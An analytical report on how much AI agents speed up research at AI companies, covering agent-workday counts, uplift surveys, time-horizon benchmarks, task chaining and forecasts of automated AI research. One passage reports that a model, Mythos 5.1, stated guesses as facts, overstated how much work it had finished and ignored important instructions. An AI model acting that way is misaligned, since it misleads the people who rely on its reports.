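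Anthropic had less evidence two months earlier. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based its February judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher mainly on a survey of 16 employees. They estimated their own productivity gains at between 30% and 700%. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which matters because each person was 6% of the sample. METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers. It would also like companies to ask managers, who may have a more realistic view of their teams' output than the team members do.

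### What an agent-workday counts

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday dates from mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, summed over all agents, including subagents that other agents start. eWeek points out that this equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. One agent per person running day and night would log nearly that much, and four running at once would reach it in just over six hours.

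An agent-hour can produce far more or far less useful work than an hour of a researcher's time. An agent might write in ten minutes what would take a person a day, or spend an hour on an approach that fails. The count of agent-hours also falls when agents get faster. If OpenAI's next model did the same work in half the time, the count would drop from 3.1 to 1.55, even though the company would be better off.

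The figure does show that OpenAI's researchers came to rely on agents quickly. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher (ranked by use of agents) was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days at that rate. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day. OpenAI doesn't pay these prices, but it gives up compute it could otherwise sell or use for experiments.

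OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, agents were producing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output, perhaps partly because a plan takes few words. The amount of text, like the number of hours, is therefore a poor guide to the importance of planning.

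Some of OpenAI's records come closer to measuring a workflow. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for asking other teams for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments were failing. Agents seem to have reduced the time researchers spend waiting for colleagues, which timing separate tasks would not capture. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown a lot too, and researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

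This evidence doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research goes, because more experiments do not necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but it expects overall progress to rise less than the use of agents or the number of experiments. It has not published an estimate comparable to Anthropic's "below 2 times".

Both companies also use AI to judge how often their agents succeed. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But people will give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat or fall while agents take over more of the work.

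### How long would the work have taken by hand?

Two studies use records to estimate time saved by asking AI models how long the same output would have taken a person. In Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's Codex, three AI models each estimated this time for all 7,524 merged changes. Epoch AI took the middle estimate for each change and added up the daily hours for each of 41 core contributors.

It then counted the days on which someone produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, a threshold nobody could reach by working late.

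| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 (partial) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 (partial) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2% in the first row represents only two days, so the early dip means little. The rise in 2026 is much too large to be due to chance, and it coincides with the sharp rise in Anthropic's code output.

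The estimated hours are less reliable than their upward trend. The three models' estimates ranked the changes in largely the same order, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If every estimate were twice the true value, the "24-hour" days would really contain 12 hours of work, which a fast engineer might finish in one long day. Overestimating by a constant factor couldn't explain the upward trend, but wordier code might explain some of it if the models give longer code higher estimates even when it is no harder to write.

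The study is also about programmers who build a software product, not researchers who test ideas. It is unclear from the results how much the typical engineer gained, because 75% of the days in the last quarter still fell below 12 hours. An engineer who finishes a day's coding by lunchtime with AI and then spends the afternoon in meetings would look the same as one who codes by hand all day.

METR's study of its own staff's Claude Code sessions estimates both the time staff spent and the time they saved. It measures time spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message to an agent, counting each period once even if the person was using several agents. An AI model estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, leaving out failed work and time spent setting up agents. METR divided these estimates by the time people spent to get the savings of 1.5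 to 13 times.

METR checked the model against 34 estimates by people, and it was usually within a factor of two to three. That is accurate enough to tell a twofold saving from a hundredfold one, but not from a fourfold one. Most errors overstated AI's usefulness. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it could not detect when one session undid the work of another. METR also asked several staff members how much time they had saved on particular days, and all their answers were lower than the study's estimates.

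The savings also apply only to work done with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours on work that Claude Code speeds up fourfold and four hours in meetings. Without AI the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5. Even that may overstate the gain in value, because people use Claude for some work they would not otherwise have done. Such work made up 27% of the work done with Claude in an internal Anthropic survey that METR cites.

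The same piece of work can look very different in different records. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a feature that would take eight hours to write by hand. The agent works for two hours while the engineer does something else, then the engineer approves the result with a short message.

| Method | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's code count | The number of lines in the feature |
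| OpenAI's agent-workdays | 0.25, for two hours of running time |
| Epoch AI's study | 8 hours' worth of output on that day |
| METR's transcript study | A 24-fold saving, from 20 minutes of attention |
| A clock from start to finish | A fourfold speedup |

The 24-fold saving matters most if the engineer has plenty of other useful work to do in the meantime. If the rest of the project has to wait for the feature, the fourfold speedup is the relevant figure. If colleagues then take a week to review the feature, the project hardly speeds up.

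### Has AI progress sped up since April?

Later reports from Anthropic suggest that AI is helping more, but not that progress has doubled. In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the company's threshold for acceleration. In August, the company reported signs that its models were speeding up automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

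Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, again found no sustained doubling caused by AI. Since Mythos Preview, benchmark scores have stayed above the old trend but have risen at about the old pace, so Anthropic now thinks the jump in scores in the spring was a one-time gain rather than the start of permanently faster progress. This fits its earlier conclusion that the jump came from particular human discoveries.

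AI could be contributing a lot even if the pace of progress is steady, since progress might have slowed without it. Anthropic calls its own use of AI "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". Benchmark trends alone therefore cannot show how much AI is helping.

Anthropic also warns that its measures lag and might miss a very recent acceleration. It removed many of its leading indicators from the public version of its August report because they are sensitive, so outsiders have to rely mostly on lagging ones.

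Anthropic has built a test from its own records to help judge whether a model could replace its research staff. In CoBench, a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The test is more realistic than most tests of single tasks because the model has to pick out the relevant information from a real company's records, but it covers only diagnosis, which is one part of the job. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

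Anthropic found that, in daily use, Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much of its work it had finished and ignored important instructions. METR's outside tests, reported in the same system card, showed similarly uneven performance. The model did impressively at training a small language model efficiently, where it could measure every improvement, although METR thinks Anthropic may have trained it on similar tasks. It fell short of experts at conceptual argument and at carrying out and writing up an open-ended research project.

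## Can AI carry out a research project from start to finish?

AI can now carry out some research projects from start to finish, as long as a person has chosen the question and decided how to score the answer. It still does worse than experts on projects without a clear score. Success on separate tasks is a poor predictor of success on a whole project, which also depends on the order of the steps, how mistakes build up and who checks the work.

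### Why the order of the steps matters

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps, which a company groups into tasks and then into jobs. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the output. AI can also do several steps in a row, using the output of each in the next, with a person checking only at the end. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain.

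The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps in a row, the data scientist checks only the draft report.

Because running steps as a chain avoids the checks between them, it can make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose checking the report takes 30 minutes, AI gets the analysis and report right 90% of the time, and the data scientist spots any failure and has AI start again. Checking then takes 33 minutes on average (30/0.9). Fetching the data by hand adds 20 minutes, for a total of 53. Having AI fetch it as a separate step would take longer, with 25 minutes of instructing and checking per attempt. But if AI fetches the data as part of the chain, there is no separate check. With an 80% chance of getting the data right, the whole chain succeeds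 72% of the time, and checking takes 42 minutes on average (30/0.72), which is 11 minutes less than when the data scientist fetches the data.

In this example, the longer chain is worthwhile only if AI gets the data right at least 62.5% of the time. An improvement from 40% to 60% would save no time, while one from 60% to 80% would save 12 minutes. Demirer and colleagues expect companies to see similar jumps when AI becomes good enough to justify reorganising the work. A steady rise in AI's scores on a task could therefore have little effect on research for a while and then suddenly have a large one.

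In the model, work also takes extra time whenever it passes from one employee to another. If one researcher with AI can do what used to take three specialists, those handovers disappear. OpenAI's researchers now ask other teams for technical support less often, which fits this prediction.

Chains save the most when the steps that AI does well are next to each other. Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing, where a teacher can hand a whole block of preparation to AI, with tutoring, where the same kinds of work alternate with questions to the student. AI research includes both kinds of work. Finding out why a training run has crashed can be one long chain. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible, reproduced the crash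 and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken a person two to three days. Exploratory research is more like tutoring, because each surprising result may change what the researcher wants to do next.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on O\*NET's tasks, using records of what people do with Claude. The tasks AI carries out tend to come one after another. Among occupations with the same share of exposed tasks, AI does less of the work where those tasks are scattered. AI is also more likely to do a given task in occupations where it does the neighbouring ones. However, a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order, and many of O\*NET's entries are not really stages of one process. The results support the idea of chains but are weak evidence of how much time chains save.

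### How mistakes build up

When AI completes more steps between checks, fewer checks are needed, but more steps can go wrong before the next one. Suppose a project has ten steps, AI has a 95% chance of getting each one right, its failures are independent, and any uncorrected failure ruins the result. The project then has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of success. If AI notices some of its failures and retries those steps once, with the same 95% chance, the project's chance of success can improve considerably.

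| Share of failures AI notices | Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| Half | 97.4% | 77% | 26% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% | 55% |
| All | 99.75% | 98% | 88% |

Noticing half of its failures and retrying those steps helps AI slightly more than raising its first-time success on each step from 95% to 97%, which would give a ten-step project a 74% chance of success. But a subtle error in the data is much harder to notice than a program that crashes, because it may still produce a plausible graph. A second attempt is also less useful if AI misunderstood the problem, since it will probably misunderstand it again.

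Steps are also rarely equally hard. The economists Gans and Goldfarb use a model that multiplies together the qualities of all the tasks in a job, so the weakest task limits the quality of the whole. Their model builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose AI gets each of nine of the ten steps right 99% of the time but chooses a worthwhile experiment only 30% of the time. Its average success rate across the steps is 92%, yet only 27% of its projects succeed. Perfecting the nine easy steps would raise that to 30%, whereas doubling its success at choosing experiments would raise it to 55%.

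A failed research project, unlike a failed shuttle launch, wastes only time and compute, so it can be tried again. If each attempt has a 27% chance of success, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 80% of the time. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, so AI should do best on projects where success is easy to measure.

### The time horizon

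An AI's time horizon is the most widely used measure that connects single tasks to longer projects. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI attempt every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

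The horizon measures how hard a task is, and AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR requires a long task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. AI has to keep its mistakes from building up, as it would in a real project.

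The horizon has grown from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, to about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the GPT-6 Astra figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The exact values are uncertain because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By May 2026 METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, and in August Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) described the measure as saturated. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November.

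The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

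However, a constant doubling time need not mean constant progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so this matters more for interpreting earlier progress than recent progress.

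AI's failures also aren't spread evenly over tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying wouldn't help with the tasks it always failed, and a project that includes one of them would fail however well AI did the rest.

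The main limitation is that METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. The people METR times are also new to the work and probably take longer than an employee who knows the project, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a working day.

These tasks seem to differ greatly from real research. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on that work, compared with a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that OpenAI's and Google's internal figures are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmarks would predict. Those predictions are converted from a combined benchmark score, not measured by METR, so some of the gap could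 come from the conversion. But Naam is probably right that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks AI can handle.

### Does AI do worse on longer tasks?

In many kinds of office work, AI does only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks. They first reported about 17,000 evaluations and now have more than 60,000. The workers judged 60% of the outputs good enough for a manager to accept without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points.

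In the earlier version of the study, Mertens and colleagues also fitted a curve to METR's data and found it much steeper than the one for their own data. Starting from a 60% success rate, their estimate implies that a tenfold increase in task length lowers success by about 26 percentage points. They suspect the curves differ because METR's tasks usually have one correct answer, while office work can be acceptable in many ways. METR's very short tasks don't explain the gap, because leaving them out hardly changed the slope. Occupation alone doesn't explain it either, since computer and mathematical jobs in their own data had about the same gentle slope as other jobs.

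Judging by OpenAI's figures, AI's success rate falls faster with task length in AI research than in office work. Doubling the length of the tasks, from 2–4 hours to 4–8 hours, lowers the success rate of OpenAI's agents by 11 percentage points, a larger drop than a tenfold increase causes in the study of office work. This suggests that a month-long research project would be more than a little harder for AI than an afternoon's work.

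The study's design may also make long tasks look easier than they are. Each task came with all the information AI needed, and the workers judged a written answer without having to use it. Research involves running experiments as well as planning them, and a plan for a two-week experiment can look fine to an experienced reader but fail on the third day.

When the curve is this flat, the time horizon is also a misleading summary. In the earlier data, the best models of mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours for minimally acceptable work, but only nine minutes for work of average quality. Because a small change in the standard can change the horizon greatly, the success rate at a given task length is safer to use.

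### Tests on whole projects

The most impressive result on a whole project comes from a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. AI agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other.

Anthropic measured how much of the gap between two scores the work recovered. The lower score was the weak supervisor's own, and the higher was the strong model's when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would have recovered 50% of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%.

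The agents, however, had 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for the two researchers. They used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour, so they may still have been cheaper. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents finished the experiments but not the whole research workflow, which at an AI company normally ends with a decision about whether to use an idea in the next model.

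A measurable goal doesn't guarantee that agents will succeed. Agents in Owen and Bye's test also had one, but their results fell far short of those from a technique that people had invented.

AI can be far better than people at tasks where it can measure every small improvement. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this doesn't mean that AI could make real training 52 times faster.

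Anthropic has also tested how well AI decides what to do next. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, showed AI models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5.

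These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so Claude could win more easily than in an ordinary comparison. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If both sets are typical, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly in over two-thirds of their decisions. The improvement between models is better evidence than the 64% itself.

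The newest tests include more work of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had AI models design new AI evaluations, a task that is part of METR's own research. Its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI is improving at this work, but METR can't easily measure how fast without an automatic score.

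In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Nobody has published a benchmark that covers a full research project at a leading AI company. Epoch AI's explanation is that outsiders know little about how these companies work and that realistic experiments need a lot of compute. Some benchmarks cover whole projects of other kinds. MirrorCode requires AI to write a large software package from scratch, while the Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects and has people grade the results. Neither tests most of what makes it hard to choose a research question.

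### What is left for people

As AI does more of the work, people spend more of their time reviewing what it produces. Suppose a team used to submit 100 code changes a week and could review 150. If AI raises submissions to 800, the team can still approve only 150, so its output rises by half while the queue grows by 650 changes a week. If AI could safely approve three-quarters of the changes without human review, it would approve 600 a week and the team could approve 150 of the remaining 200, for a total of 750.

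An AI reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so AI review is a useful addition to human review. But the finding doesn't show that AI could replace human reviewers, who may catch bugs that the AI would miss.

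Review has not stopped research from speeding up so far. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to review.

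People also still choose most of the problems. Anthropic argues that this need not slow progress much, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting the direction is only a few per cent of the work, each researcher can direct far more of it than before. But Anthropic says its staff now have many more ideas than the company can pursue. Suppose AI prepares 100 experiments, one in ten is worth running, and there are enough chips for ten. Picking at random would yield one useful experiment on average, while a researcher three times as likely to pick a useful one would get three. Both numbers would stay the same if AI prepared 1,000 experiments instead, so good judgement about which to run would remain just as valuable.

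Deciding which results to trust may be the hardest part of a project to hand over. In the ten-step project with no error correction, 40% of the results are wrong. If a researcher's final check catches 80% of the wrong results and passes all the correct ones, about 12% of the accepted results will still be wrong. If it catches only half of the wrong results, 25% will be. Checking is also harder for someone who did not do the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

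## What dates do forecasting models give, and how well have forecasts done?

In August 2026, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project used the same model to predict when the leading AI company would have an Automated Coder, an AI it would rather keep than its human software engineers. Their median dates were November 2027 (Daniel Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Less than three months later, all three thought AI that could also replace the company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

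### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model projects how capable AI will become from expected growth in compute, research staff and the efficiency of algorithms. It measures capability as effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. To get a date, a forecaster also has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways to do this:

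- *Time horizon.* The forecaster estimates how the time horizon grows with effective compute and chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would need. This was the original method.
- *Coding uplift.* The forecaster estimates how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies, and how quickly that gain is growing. These estimates fix the model's curve for the automation of coding, which shows when AI alone would be worth more than the engineers alone.
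- *Revenue.* The forecaster extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI developer and guesses how high it will be when an Automated Coder arrives.

Revenue is the least direct of the three. It has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which takes about a year at the current pace. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. At six times a year, revenue would reach the level needed for an Automated Coder in about 15 months if that level were ten times today's revenue, or 23 months if it were thirty times. A company can also increase revenue by giving customers a larger share of its chips, without its AI getting better at coding.

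The forecasters now give most weight to uplift because they see two serious problems with the time horizon. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecasters also disagree with other researchers about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less effective compute than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, points out that the assumption made about this could alone move the model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

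A rough calculation shows why the same assumption matters less for uplift. In the table below, the time horizon grows from 3.1 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, and uplift grows from 2 to 20. The starting horizon is the 80% horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The first doubling takes four months for the horizon and five months for the gain from AI.

| Time each doubling takes | Time horizon reaches a year | Uplift reaches 20 |
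|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 37 months | 21 months |
| 10% less than the last | 25 months | 18 months |
| 20% less than the last | 17 months | 15 months |

A small change in the pace of doubling affects a forecast based on uplift from AI less than one based on the time horizon, because uplift has only about four doublings to go and the horizon has more than nine. But uplift is much harder to measure, as METR's second trial showed.

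### The uplift model in numbers

Lifland and colleagues also offer a simpler model that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the gain. If the gain doubles every *D* months, the wait is:

months = *D* × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

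| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Required uplift | Wait | Date, from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row uses the uplift that the full model associates with an Automated Coder, which delays the date by less than four months. The date depends far more on how much AI helps today, because in the model a company with an uplift of 1.2 is a year behind one with an uplift of 2.

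Kokotajlo puts today's uplift at 2, which is a reasonable compromise between three estimates that measure different things. He treats 1.04, from METR's second trial of time per task, as roughly a lower bound. The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's poll about people's total output. He also used a private estimate of 1.7 by Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all labour in AI R&D.

The doubling time is based on two surveys of Anthropic's staff. The first, in September 2025, gave an uplift of 1.25, and the second, in April 2026, gave 4. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, therefore grew twelvefold in seven months, implying a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

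The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown between surveys. This is right if staff report, say, twice the true gain in both. But the surveys aren't very comparable, since the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from another group. Exaggeration may also have grown as agents led people to take on "Cadillac tasks", which they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI.

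### Do three matching dates count as three pieces of evidence?

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from the time horizon, uplift and revenue. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they implied, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

It is a fairly weak reason because the same person chose all the inputs, and someone who already expects an Automated Coder in about 2027 may find the numbers that lead there more plausible. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at results first, but they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs for uplift.

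The three methods also share most of the model. Each sets a capability level that an Automated Coder needs, then uses the same projection of when AI will reach it. If that projection is a year too slow, all three dates are likely to be too late, however well they agree. Halstead noted that the inputs for compute and labour had not changed since December 2025 and that he now expected more spending on AI than they implied.

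Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates are 26 months apart, although they used the same model and discussed the same evidence. Part of that gap comes from how they adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 when his own median was 2030. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the output, but moved the date a month earlier. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

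That month came from a fourth method, which compares real progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would bring it in early 2028. Kokotajlo called this another "interesting convergence", but he helped write the scenario, so this method isn't independent of his views either.

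### Forecasts in other units

Kwa's model from February 2026 forecasts the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use the time horizon. Its median date for automating more than 99% of tasks is 2032.

The model assumes that people do whatever tasks AI can't, and that automated tasks never slow them down. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks, labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive. Kwa put the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which would make labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. At 99%, labour would be 100 times as productive.

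The share of tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but nobody knows how steep the curve is. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks at the start of 2026 and effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the model's initial rate. AI would then reach 99% in early 2029 with the steepest curve and in mid-2034 with the flattest. The full model lets the growth rate change, but its results are also very sensitive to the curve's steepness.

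Kwa's date is nearly five years later than Kokotajlo's, but the two dates are for different milestones. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 20 corresponds to automating 95% of tasks. With a middling curve and the same growth, going from 95% to 99% would take almost two more years. Kwa's tasks also include all of AI research, whereas the Automated Coder only has to write software. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates everything and has no superhuman judgement about which experiments to run. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

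Jack Clark's forecast covers the whole workflow of building a model. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives at least a 60% chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. Clark defines this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Axios described the forecast as an AI actually training its successor, which is a harder condition to meet. In an interview with Axios, Clark imagined telling the system to make a better version of itself and watching it do so, but did not say how much better the new version would have to be. The forecast is a judgement based on public information, so it has no parameters to check.

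In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt gives a probability of a little under 30% for full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. This is half the probability Clark gives for nearly the same event by the same date. Both forecasts cover the whole of AI research, so most of this disagreement must be about AI rather than the unit of analysis.

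Greenblatt's post also shows how widely one person's forecasts for tasks and for whole research can differ. Greenblatt expected AI to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. Kokotajlo's time-horizon method requires only a one-year horizon for an Automated Coder, though at 80% success and on METR's mix of tasks. Using Greenblatt's horizon in that method would imply that the Automated Coder was about to arrive, but Greenblatt thought full automation within two more years was unlikely.

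### The November revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) soon provided a test of the August dates. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

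Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a research speedup of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The forecasters may have underestimated how much AI helps researchers. Kokotajlo's simple model implies a coding uplift of about 2.5 by November. Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Model as requiring a researcher uplift of 8 to double the pace of progress. If the pace rises as a fixed power of uplift, a speedup of 1.7 would then need an uplift of about 5. With Kwa's exponent of 0.55, the same speedup would need an uplift of only about 2.6, close to Kokotajlo's figure, so the AI Futures Model may instead have underestimated how much labour matters relative to compute.

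METR's estimate could also be too high. When METR included other companies' models in the analysis, the acceleration fell from 2 to 1.4. Using 80% as an exponent reduces 2 to about 1.7 and 1.4 to about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily judge which figure is better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely agreed with METR but later became less comfortable with its conclusion. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments is a likely driver. If Anthropic's researchers could simply run more experiments, AI deserves less than 80% of the credit. The objection is serious because productive researchers tend to run short of compute for experiments.

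Lifland and colleagues' new forecasts are for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They dated it in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Date |
|---|---|
| Skill at choosing experiments ("research taste") | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's reports of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
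| Share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only runs with a speedup of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

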